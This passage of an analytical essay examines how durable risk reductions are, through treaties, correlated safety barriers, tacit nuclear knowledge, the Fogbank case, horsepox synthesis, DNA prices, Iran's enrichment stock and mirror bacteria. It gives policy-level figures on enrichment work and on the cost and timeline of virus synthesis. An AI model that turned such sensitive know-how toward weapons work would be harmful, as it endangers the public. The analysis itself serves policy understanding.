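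*Double catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes how an extreme catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic, might leave nobody able to keep a stratospheric geoengineering programme running, so that survivors would also face rapid warming. Backup aircraft make a mechanical failure much less dangerous, but they would help less if the same catastrophe disabled the countries operating them. The backups would also need upkeep for as long as the programme was masking a dangerous amount of warming.

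### How long laws and treaties last

Many barriers depend on a law, and laws can last longer than people expect. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that American voters had accepted or rejected since 1900, all in referendums decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. The outcome of such a close vote is largely a matter of chance, so the policies that barely failed are a good guide to what would have happened to those that barely passed if they had failed too.

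A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force. So were just under 40% of those that barely failed, because supporters had passed them later. Winning the vote therefore raised a policy's chance of being in force by about 40 percentage points. Looking only at the surviving laws would make that effect seem about twice as large. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades, as supporters passed policies that had initially failed, and much more slowly after that.

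Freitas-Groff's preferred explanation is that people stop paying attention. After a referendum, politicians and campaigners move on, and a law stays in place because repealing it would also take effort. Inattention can therefore keep a safety law on the books for a century while the inspections that make it effective gradually stop. The ban on CFC-11 remained in force while factories were breaking it. Freitas-Groff recorded whether a policy or some version of it was in place, so his figures don't measure how well officials enforced it.

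His results also come mainly from American states. Smaller samples from the US Congress and other countries showed a similar pattern, although proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Policies likely to attract more interest after the vote persisted less, which matters for laws that restrict a powerful industry, because its lobbyists have a reason to keep paying attention. Australia, for example, repealed its carbon tax in 2014, two years after introducing it.

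Withdrawals from treaties are also uncommon overall. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,550 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral agreements since 1945. That is fewer than three withdrawals for every ten agreements over up to six decades, even though most of them have several members that could leave.

This low average may be misleading for weapons treaties, because governments reconsider them when they feel threatened. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the one banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, citing the danger from Russia. If these had been five independent decisions, each with a small yearly probability, it would have been almost impossible for all five countries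 to give notice in the same year.

A treaty can also end without anyone leaving it. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It was due to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 without a replacement, as Kristensen and Korda record.

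The treaty had been weakening for years before that. The two countries stopped inspecting each other's bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. The countries exchanged official figures under the treaty, so the limits and an important means of checking them ended together. Satellites can still be used to count missile silos without New START, but they can't show how many warheads are inside a missile. By contrast, stations that measure CFC-11 would still work if a country left the Montreal Protocol.

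### When one cause ends several barriers

Adding more barriers can protect against the loss of any one of them. Safety engineers call this layers of protection. The idea, as Hendershot explains, is that enough layers make the chance of all of them failing at once acceptably small. People often estimate that chance by multiplying the layers' individual failure probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

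Suppose the town with the tank of toxic gas has an alarm and a guard, and each is out of action 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the town has no protection $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of the time.

But the council pays for both of them. Suppose that 5% of the time it is short of money, and neither maintains the alarm nor employs the guard. The rest of the time each barrier fails for its own reasons with probability $q$. For each to be out of action 10% of the time overall, $q$ must be about 5.3%, since $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053 \approx 0.10$. The probability that both are out of action is then

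$$P(\text{both}) = c + (1-c)\,q^2 = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2 \approx 5.3\%,$$

where $c$ is the share of time when the council is short of money. The alarm and the guard are each as reliable as before, but the town is unprotected more than five times as often.

A third barrier that depends on the same budget would only reduce the 5.3% to about 5.0%. If the council instead set aside enough money to keep both barriers working through half of its financial crises, the figure would fall to about 2.8%. The council could also ask someone else to pay for one barrier.

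Something similar happened at Bhopal. The plant had a refrigeration system to keep the methyl isocyanate cool, a scrubber to absorb escaping vapour and a flare to burn whatever got past the scrubber. On the night of the leak in 1984, the refrigeration was off, the scrubber wasn't ready and the flare was out of use. These failures weren't independent. The plant was losing money, and its managers had weakened all three systems by cutting staff and maintenance.

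## Knowledge that survives the hazard

A town that has emptied its tank of toxic gas no longer needs the alarm or the guard, but someone could still make more gas. How soon depends partly on what people know. A recipe in the library helps but leaves things out. A cook who follows a good recipe for puff pastry may still ruin the first few batches, because the cook can't learn from a book how the dough should feel.

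The written recipe is explicit knowledge, which people can copy easily. The feel of the dough is tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century, said that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis gives an example from 1930s physics in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. A group at Berkeley published many papers about its cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, but only people who had already built one managed to build another elsewhere. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it would work.

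Tacit knowledge can also be built into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that laboratories can now buy and train their staff to use.

### Could people uninvent the bomb?

People often say that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb, so nuclear disarmament could never be permanent. MacKenzie and Spinardi disagree. They also put their case to newspaper readers in 1995, under the title *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

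1. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as textbook physics.
2. Tacit knowledge lasts only while people practise it and pass it on.
3. If all design work stopped for long enough, the tacit knowledge would disappear, and anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to go through something like the original invention.

They call this uninvention in an "important (though qualified) sense". The physics would survive in textbooks, and a government could still reinvent the weapons, but doing so would be much harder than most people suppose.

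Their evidence that building the bomb requires tacit knowledge comes from its history. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, expected the design to be easy once they had enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

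Other countries found the bomb hard to copy. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, with a sketch and measurements. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, yet they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project had, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Iraq later bought key equipment abroad but still needed time to learn how to use it.

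The Soviet delay can't be attributed to a lack of tacit knowledge alone, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium after a devastating war. Dennis describes a case without that complication, the second weapons laboratory that the United States set up at Livermore in 1952. Its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, one so badly that it left the test tower standing. They were also trying new designs and materials, so inexperience wasn't the only reason.

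Explicit knowledge can get people far in designing a bomb. In an American experiment in the 1960s, three outsiders worked part-time for three years on a bomb design. A Livermore weapons designer later told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", according to Nautilus, but they never had to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument is therefore stronger for a modern arsenal of compact, reliable warheads than for a single crude bomb.

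As for how quickly the skill would disappear, few people have it to begin with. Dennis reports that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 designers at that level. Suppose a country with 50 such designers stops all weapons work and trains no replacements, and their retirements are spread evenly over the next 30 years. After $t$ years, the number still of working age is

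$$N(t) = 50\left(1 - \frac{t}{30}\right).$$

After 15 years, 25 of the designers could still teach a new generation. After 30 years, a government that changed its mind would have to rely on whichever retired designers were still alive and remembered enough.

### The trouble with Fogbank

The United States had a small version of this problem without disarming. Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in some American warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, then closed and mostly dismantled the factory. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, began refurbishing the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again.

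The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had lost knowledge of how to make the material. NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late, after spending $69 million to deal with the problem.

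NNSA denied having forgotten anything. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it still had the recipe but had needed to create a new production line from scratch. It admitted that the retirement of experienced staff had made this harder, but said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original.

If GAO is right, even a rich country with working weapons laboratories can lose important know-how within about twenty years. If NNSA is right instead, the country kept the knowledge and lost only a factory and a practised workforce, which money could replace. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because written instructions can survive after the people who could follow them have gone.

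The surviving recipe may also have been incomplete. A Los Alamos journal published its own account in 2009, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". According to The War Zone's summary in *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff reconstructed the process from historical records and produced a purer material than before, but the warhead needed the old impurities, so they had to change the process to put them back. The original workers may not have known that the impurities mattered, in which case they couldn't have warned their successors even if they had stayed.

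The cost and the delay both overstate how much the United States had forgotten. Of the $69 million, NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute material and $24 million on keeping a warhead assembly plant on standby. The new Fogbank factory also opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and GAO notes that the whole programme was delayed by almost exactly the same amount. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group critical of the weapons programme, concludes that recovering Fogbank took only some extra emphasis.

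NNSA could have avoided some of the trouble. It had considered a substitute in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Yet its own review of an earlier programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

Fogbank is therefore good evidence that written records may not be enough, but weaker evidence that the loss is permanent. NNSA was able to make the material again within about eight years of deciding to do so, but it had the advantages of a surviving small pilot plant and continuing work on other weapons. A country that had disarmed completely would have neither advantage, but it might not need Fogbank, because it could choose a simpler weapon or find a substitute.

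### Is it easier the second time?

Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, thinks irreversible disarmament is a fiction. In *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), he argues that building nuclear weapons again would be "vastly easier that second time", because everyone knows they are possible and many people understand the basics.

A second attempt would certainly avoid some work, such as finding out whether a chain reaction would happen at all, which American scientists had to do before the Manhattan Project. But knowing that something is possible doesn't give people the skill to do it. From August 1945 Soviet designers knew that the bomb worked and had a detailed description of it, yet they needed four years to build one. Ford himself says that reviving America's weapons factories is difficult, slow and expensive.

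Ford also doubts that governments should want disarmament to be irreversible. After the Cold War the United States kept some retired warheads in storage as insurance, and he believes that without them it would have reduced its deployed arsenal much more slowly. If he is right, governments may make larger reductions when those reductions are easy to reverse.

Another objection concerns what tacit knowledge is. MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise skills that die with the people who hold them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) recounts a different view from Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke, who describe knowledge that a whole system of institutions, equipment and shared ideas must keep repairing and revising. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, its laboratories spent heavily on computer models and experiments that could partly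 replace tests. On Sims and Henke's view, a country can lose one generation's skills without losing its weapons, as long as it keeps paying to develop new skills. Critics at the time doubted that simulation could replace what designers had learned from real explosions.

Ritchie accepts that a determined government could probably rearm, given enough time and money. But he thinks it would need much more than designers, because an arsenal also depends on materials, factories, institutions and a widespread belief that the weapons are worth having. A country can let all of these decline. He distinguishes weak decline, in which people stop using a technology but keep what they need to restart it, from strong decline, in which the materials and skills have disappeared.

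His main example is the United States after the Cold War, where weak decline began to turn into strong decline even though the government wanted to keep its weapons. When the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed, the country had to stop making one type of warhead, and an official estimated that moving the plant's work elsewhere would take at least 12 years.

The ability to test nuclear weapons declined in a similar way. From 1993 a presidential directive required the weapons laboratories to be able to carry out an underground test within two to three years. They held exercises and kept a list of retired experts to call on. Even so, a 2021 study from Johns Hopkins University found that the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment was no longer in use. It quoted a retired Los Alamos official who thought testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

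That may be true of a full testing programme, but a basic test could be much quicker. In 2017 the US Department of Energy planned on 6 to 10 months for a simple test with some rules waived, and 60 months for a test to develop a new capability. Reversal time can therefore vary greatly within one country, depending on what its government wants to bring back.

Ritchie calls his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has disarmed. The American example shows that skills and factories decay without upkeep, and that a government can stop the decay if it notices in time. It supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that rearming after a long gap would be slow, though it can't show that the gap would become permanent.

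### Horsepox from mail-order DNA

Explicit knowledge is easier to turn into a hazard in biology. A virus's genetic sequence is information that anyone can copy, and companies make DNA to order. In 2016 Ryan Noyce and David Evans of the University of Alberta used DNA from a commercial supplier to make infectious horsepox, a virus that had apparently died out in nature. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is closely related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox.

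The project cost $100,000 and took six months, according to Live Science's *People Could Make Smallpox from Scratch in a Lab, Scientists Warn*. Michigan Public (2018) gives about the same figure for the DNA alone, so the full cost with salaries and equipment may have been higher. The researchers hoped horsepox would make a safer smallpox vaccine. Seth Lederman, who worked with them, said he wouldn't have been interested in synthesising the virus if he had known a natural sample was available. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one and later said it would have shared it.

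Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, accept that any method for assembling horsepox could also produce variola. But they say the work requires advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have, and that published methods leave out details familiar to experts.

Specialists disagreed about how much the experiment would help someone trying to recreate smallpox. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that publishing it made this technically easier, because the paper described problems others would meet and how the team had handled them. He quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised WHO on smallpox research, as saying the paper contained things he "wouldn't know how to do". DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox,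 an Orthopoxvirus*, had concluded before the paper came out that such work would remain technically challenging even after publication. They thought the experiment demonstrated abilities that scientists were already assumed to have.

These views are partly compatible, because a paper might save a skilled team months of trial and error and still be of little use to an amateur. The disagreement is more about how many teams have enough skill to benefit and whether that number will grow.

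Koblentz (2017), in *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus*, expects the expertise needed to make variola to spread. He is most worried that many more people will gain it if laboratories start making related viruses routinely, for vaccines and research. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that tacit knowledge of nuclear weapons design could be lost if people stopped practising it, and by the same reasoning tacit knowledge of virus engineering should spread as more people practise it. Disarmament could end most nuclear weapons design, which has few other uses, but people are unlikely to give up virus engineering because it might lead to better vaccines and cancer treatments.

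Barriers against misuse therefore have to last as long as the knowledge does. WHO recommends that nobody outside the two authorised smallpox repositories hold more than 20% of the variola genome, but Noyce and Evans say most biologists don't know about its guidelines. DNA companies also check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. DiEuliis and colleagues think no policy can remove the ability to recreate these viruses, so they favour rules that make illicit work more difficult and easier to detect.

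Eradicating smallpox achieved something lasting, because a virus that somebody must deliberately rebuild is much less dangerous than one that infects millions of people every year. But eradication alone can't guarantee that smallpox will never return. Noyce and Evans conclude that "no disease-causing organism can forever be eradicated", and Inglesby points out that almost nobody today is immunised against smallpox.

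### The price of DNA

The sharp fall in the price of DNA is one reason to expect more people to acquire these skills. Noyce and Evans report that the cost of gene synthesis (making a gene-length piece of DNA to order) fell roughly 250-fold in ten years. They took most of their data from Robert Carlson, who has tracked these prices since 2000. The longer series in Carlson (2022) shows a slower fall.

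| Year | Price of gene synthesis, US dollars per base |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 25 |
| 2003 | 4 |
| 2006 | 1 |
| 2009 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 0.15 |
| 2016 | 0.03 |
| 2017 | 0.02 |

A base is one "letter" of the genetic code. If the price falls by a factor of $F$ over $T$ years, the average time it takes to halve is

$$h = \frac{T}{\log_2 F}.$$

A 250-fold fall in ten years means the price halves about every 15 months. In Carlson's series, the price fell about 33-fold between 2006 and 2016, halving roughly every two years. Noyce and Evans took their latest price from a different source, which may explain some of the gap.

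More recent prices don't continue the trend. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* (2026) found four suppliers advertising prices of 7 to 15 cents per base pair in August 2026. Another supplier, Elegen (2026), had cut its lowest list price to 7 cents in January. A base pair is one position on double-stranded DNA, so these prices are roughly comparable with Carlson's, and they are several times his 2017 figure. They suggest that the rapid fall has stopped, at least for ordinary customers, but they don't prove that DNA has become more expensive, because advertised prices may differ from those in his surveys. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* likewise describes only a gradual decline over the past decade, to between €0.10 and €0.30 per base.

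Carlson warned that DNA prices were not guaranteed to keep falling. Some companies sold DNA for less than it cost to make and then went bankrupt, so prices could rise when the surviving companies stopped selling at a loss. He notes in *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) that short pieces of DNA made in very small volumes, on devices called arrays, may now cost a tenth of a cent per base or less, though reliable figures are hard to find. Customers would still have to pay someone to join the pieces.

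Price was probably not the main obstacle to recreating a virus, since many laboratories could already afford $100,000. Cheaper DNA matters mainly because it lets more people practise. Even if prices don't fall, manufacturers could reduce the need for skill by building more of the work into kits and machines, as they did with PCR.

### Knowledge that protects

Knowledge can also outlast the barriers it helped people build. If a village's flood wall collapses, the villagers can replace it sooner when someone remembers how to build one, though they have no protection until the new wall is finished.

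Knowledge that could bring back an old disease can also help to fight a new one. Scientists developed COVID-19 tests and vaccines unusually quickly. WHO's smallpox research committee, meeting in November 2021, put this down to plentiful money, political will and the worldwide sharing of the virus's genetic sequence. The committee also noted that a laboratory in one country had rebuilt the virus from its sequence before that country reported its first case, which helped researchers to prepare. Scientists had used the same kind of technology to recreate horsepox.

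Knowing how to make a vaccine doesn't protect people until factories have produced the doses and health workers have given them. Those steps can take much longer than making a small amount of virus in a laboratory. Vaccine makers still know how to protect people against smallpox, for example, but most people have no immunity, and the limited vaccine reserves are concentrated in a few countries.

Cheap solar power is an example from climate change. If a government repeals its carbon tax, engineers still know how to make solar panels, and the panels stay cheap. Carlson argues in *How Fast Is The Energy Transition Going?* (Planetary Technologies, 2025) that solar power has an economic advantage over every other way of generating electricity. He estimates that the world's factories can make about 1.5 terawatts of panels a year. Analysts at BloombergNEF forecast a sharp slowdown in the growth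 of installations, but Carlson sees no clear economic reason for one.

Making solar panels takes practice, just as making Fogbank did. But millions of customers pay for solar panels, so manufacturers have a reason to maintain the skill even if climate policy weakens. Only the government needed Fogbank, and its factory closed when the government stopped ordering it. Solar manufacturing is concentrated in China, however, so other countries might have to relearn part of the skill if they lost access to Chinese factories. Cheap panels also don't prevent anyone from burning coal, particularly owners who want to keep existing coal plants running.

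## Three kinds of gain, or three parts of every gain

People reduce risk by removing hazards and by putting up barriers. Surviving knowledge, such as a published method for making something dangerous, doesn't reduce risk. It is a condition that can accompany either kind of gain, rather than a third kind.

Removal and barriers overlap too. A hazard that people know how to recreate stays away only while something stops them or they don't want it. Health workers eradicated smallpox, but governments still guard two stocks of the virus. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) similarly describes nuclear disarmament as a process that governments must maintain long after the last weapons and factories have gone. That process needs inspections, other governments willing to act on what inspectors find, and a world stable enough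 that no state feels it has to rearm. If every removal needs a barrier in this way, one could argue that barriers are the only kind of gain.

That goes too far, because guarding two laboratories is much easier than vaccinating the world's population. A lapse also does less immediate harm if someone would first have to rebuild the virus.

The objection is right that one gain can involve all three notions, so they work better as questions to ask of any gain:

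1. What stock is left, counting the materials and machines for making more as well as the hazard itself?
2. What upkeep does the gain need?
3. What knowledge remains?

The town that emptied its gas tank might have no gas but still own the equipment to make it. A by-law might forbid restarting that equipment, and the recipe might be in the library. Calling all of this "hazard removal" would leave out the equipment and the by-law.

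The answers depend on one another. A town that scraps the equipment can worry less about the by-law. Knowledge can even act as a barrier. Cliff and colleagues recount the writer Jonathan Schell's argument that, in a world without nuclear weapons, a state would hesitate to rebuild its arsenal because others would know how to follow quickly. The US National Academy of Sciences warned that states that were all ready to rebuild might race to do so in a crisis.

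### Irreversibility as a scale

Cliff and colleagues wrote their 2011 study for VERTIC, a London organisation that works on how to check whether governments keep their agreements. Their proposal to grade disarmament by the cost and difficulty of reversing it gives the three questions more exact content. Once a state has dismantled all its warheads, they say, its place on the scale depends above all on:

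- how much plutonium or highly enriched uranium it has in intact pits, which could go straight back into warheads
- how much it has in other forms
- whether it can produce more of this material and shape it into pits
- whether it has anywhere to assemble warheads
- whether it has missiles or aircraft that could deliver them reliably

Everything on this list is stock, if stock includes machines. The study also treats knowledge and inspections as critically important, but as influences on how a state would use the stock. Inspectors can deter a government from rearming because they can raise the alarm, but they can't physically stop it.

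The study divides the scale into five levels. At the lowest, a state has dismantled its warheads and stopped producing material for weapons. At the second, it has also destroyed the warheads' pits. At the third, it has destroyed all its highly enriched uranium and plutonium as well, and lets inspectors monitor its nuclear sites. At the fourth, it has closed every plant that could make more, including civilian ones. At the highest, it has given up all its nuclear facilities, even power reactors, which would be a serious loss for a country that depends on them for electricity. A state that has only taken its warheads off its missiles is below the lowest level, and could put them back within hours or days.

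Cost and difficulty are hard to measure, but time is easier. Cliff and colleagues point out that governments can plan better if they can estimate a disarmed state's reversal time. This is the time from the decision to rearm until the state has rebuilt and deployed a certain number of weapons. The definition has to include the number because building one crude bomb takes much less time than building a modern arsenal.

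A government can do some of the work in parallel, so the slowest part determines the total. Let $t_m$ be the time needed to obtain the material, $t_p$ the time to shape it into pits, $t_a$ the time to build an assembly plant and $t_d$ the time to prepare missiles. If final assembly is quick, the reversal time is roughly

$$T = \max(t_m + t_p,\; t_a,\; t_d).$$

Suppose a disarmed state has kept its plutonium, so that $t_m = 0$, and needs one year to make pits, two to build an assembly plant and one to prepare missiles. Its reversal time is two years. If it scraps its missiles and would need two years to replace them, the reversal time is still two years. If it instead destroys its plutonium and the plants that produce it, and would need six years to obtain more, the reversal time rises to seven. Closing the plutonium plants achieves little if the state already has all the plutonium it needs.

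This formula has no separate term for knowledge because knowledge affects how long each task takes. A state with experienced engineers might build its assembly plant in two years, while one whose engineers have all retired might need five.

Some steps are much quicker to take than to undo. Cliff and colleagues describe a proposal by Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, to disable warheads that are waiting for dismantlement. The pit of a modern warhead is a hollow sphere with a tiny tube leading into it. Technicians would push steel wire through the tube until a tangle filled the sphere, so that the warhead's explosives could no longer compress the pit enough to start a chain reaction. Bunn thought that technicians could in principle disable thousands of warheads this way in a few weeks. To undo the work, a government would have to remove each pit, cut it open and remake it.

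### Iran after the strikes

In June 2025 Israel and the United States tried to remove a nuclear hazard in Iran by force. Iran had no nuclear weapons and has repeatedly denied seeking them, but it had enriched uranium to near weapons grade. Since Iran had no arsenal to restore, the nearest equivalent of reversal time is the time it would need to build its first bomb.

Israel attacked from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects them. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the attacks affected three enrichment plants, four plants that process uranium or make fuel, and an unfinished reactor. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank, estimated that the attacks knocked out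 nearly 22,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) adds that satellite images show damage to the plant where Iran made centrifuges.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 and paused with a truce on 7 April. This time the United States focused on conventional military targets, but Israel hit several nuclear sites, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

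**What stock is left?** The attackers destroyed machines, but much of the uranium may have survived. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium at that level has already had much more than two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90%.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in units of separative work. If centrifuges turn $F$ kilograms of feed into $P$ kilograms of product and $W$ kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 fractions $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$, the work is

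$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Making a kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium, which is about 0.7% uranium-235, takes about 193 units of enrichment work if the waste still contains 0.3%. Starting from 60% uranium and leaving waste at 20%, it takes about 2.2 units, so roughly 99% of the work is already done. On these assumptions, Iran's stock would yield about 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which is consistent with the IAEA's assessment that the stock would be enough for ten bombs.

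This is why destroying thousands of centrifuges achieved less than it might seem. Iran would need only a small fraction of its old capacity to finish enriching its uranium, and nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it still has. Since February 2021, the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make them. It also doesn't know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the attacks began.

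**What upkeep does the gain need?** It needs inspectors most of all. After the attacks, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in September, but Iran declared the agreement terminated in November. Inspectors have since visited the undamaged sites that contain nuclear material, but Iran hasn't let them into the bombed ones. The agency aims to detect within one month if a country diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. By February 2026, it had been unable to check Iran's stock of this uranium for more than eight months.

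Iran says that the attacks and the threat of more made normal inspections impossible, while the IAEA says that Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors never stopped. Whoever is right, the strikes removed part of the hazard, and after them normal inspections, an important barrier against the rest, were lost.

**What knowledge remains?** Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thinks no ordinary war could destroy that knowledge. "You cannot unlearn what you've learned," he said in a March 2026 interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He compared a centrifuge to a sophisticated washing machine, because making a centrifuge mostly requires shaping and welding metal very precisely, which dozens of ordinary workshops might be able to do.

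Israel also attacked the people who held the knowledge. Padovan, in *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, reports that Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists in June 2025, nine of them at the same time in their homes. It also struck two universities and a building that may have held a copy of Iran's nuclear archive. Padovan applies MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge and concludes that the killings probably set Iran back by years, but did not cause the break between generations that would be needed for the skill to be lost. Scientists survived, universities still train new ones, and Russia might help.

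David Albright, a former inspector who runs the think tank that counted the centrifuges, puts more weight on the killings. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he told Reuters. He and Grossi may both be right, because they are talking about different skills. Many Iranians have practised making centrifuges, but far fewer have worked on bomb design, so losing some of those few could matter more.

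### How far back the strikes set Iran

NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) describes an early American assessment that estimated the setback at only a few months. In June 2025, Michigan Public reported that Grossi also thought Iran could have a few groups of centrifuges running again within months.

Later American estimates were somewhat longer. Arab News cited anonymous officials as saying that before the strikes Iran could probably have built a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards the estimate was nine months to a year, and two months of war in 2026 didn't change it. The strikes therefore added about six months, taking the middle of each range. These estimates count from when Iran's leaders decide to build a bomb, so they don't predict the date Iran will have one.

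Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said in written testimony in March 2026 that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium since the strikes. She left this out of her spoken remarks, and when a senator asked why, she said she had been short of time (Defense One, 2026). Grossi told CBS News that he didn't disagree, since satellite images showed no major activity, but he stressed that Iran still had the knowledge and industry to rebuild.

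It was unclear what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. In June 2026 American officials read journalists a draft agreement under which Iran would at least dilute it, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Dilution would remove far more of the hazard than bombing another empty centrifuge hall, because Iran would have to repeat most of the enrichment to reverse it. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that in November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country. Iran could still dilute it there, but inspectors would have to see the uranium to confirm the dilution. On 13 November they still had no access to any of the bombed sites, and the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters'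 *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### A hazard that nobody has made

The three questions fit less well when the hazard has never existed, as with mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems couldn't recognise it properly, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. They urged colleagues not to make one unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. They thought making one was at least a decade away.

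If researchers follow this advice, they will reduce a risk by never creating the hazard, as if they had decided never to build the gas tank. Their restraint doesn't remove a hazard, because none exists, and it isn't quite a barrier either, because a barrier stands between an existing hazard and harm.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so there is no stock to remove, and the questions about upkeep and knowledge are more useful. Restraint needs upkeep because new researchers have to learn why their predecessors held back, and a single determined laboratory could ignore their reasons. Knowledge of how to make a mirror bacterium is incomplete, and nobody has the tacit skill that comes from having done it. But scientists have good reasons to study mirror-image molecules, because the body breaks them down slowly and they might therefore make long-lasting medicines. Some of what scientists learn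 could also help someone build a whole mirror cell.

A country that gives up its nuclear weapons may therefore need longer to rebuild them as its designers retire. A first mirror bacterium, by contrast, is likely to take less time to make as related research advances, even if nobody is trying to make one. Any rule against making one would need more attention over the years, while the original warning was becoming less familiar.

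### When nobody wants it back

South Africa shows that a gain can last even when it is fairly easy to reverse. It secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, which international inspectors verified in the early 1990s. It kept the highly enriched uranium from the weapons, so it never reached the third level on Cliff and colleagues' scale, but it has stayed disarmed for more than thirty years.

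The most likely explanation is that its government stopped wanting the bombs. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the country hoped to end its isolation, so it had more to gain by giving up the weapons than by keeping them. Answering the three questions would not reveal this, because they cover the means of bringing a hazard back and not the wish to do so. Mayhew and colleagues suggest that keeping states from wanting nuclear weapons again may be the hardest part of maintaining disarmament.

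A simple model shows how much the wish can matter. Suppose that each year there is a probability $w$ that a government decides to bring the hazard back, and that it then needs $T$ years to succeed. On average the gain lasts

$$L = \frac{1}{w} + T.$$

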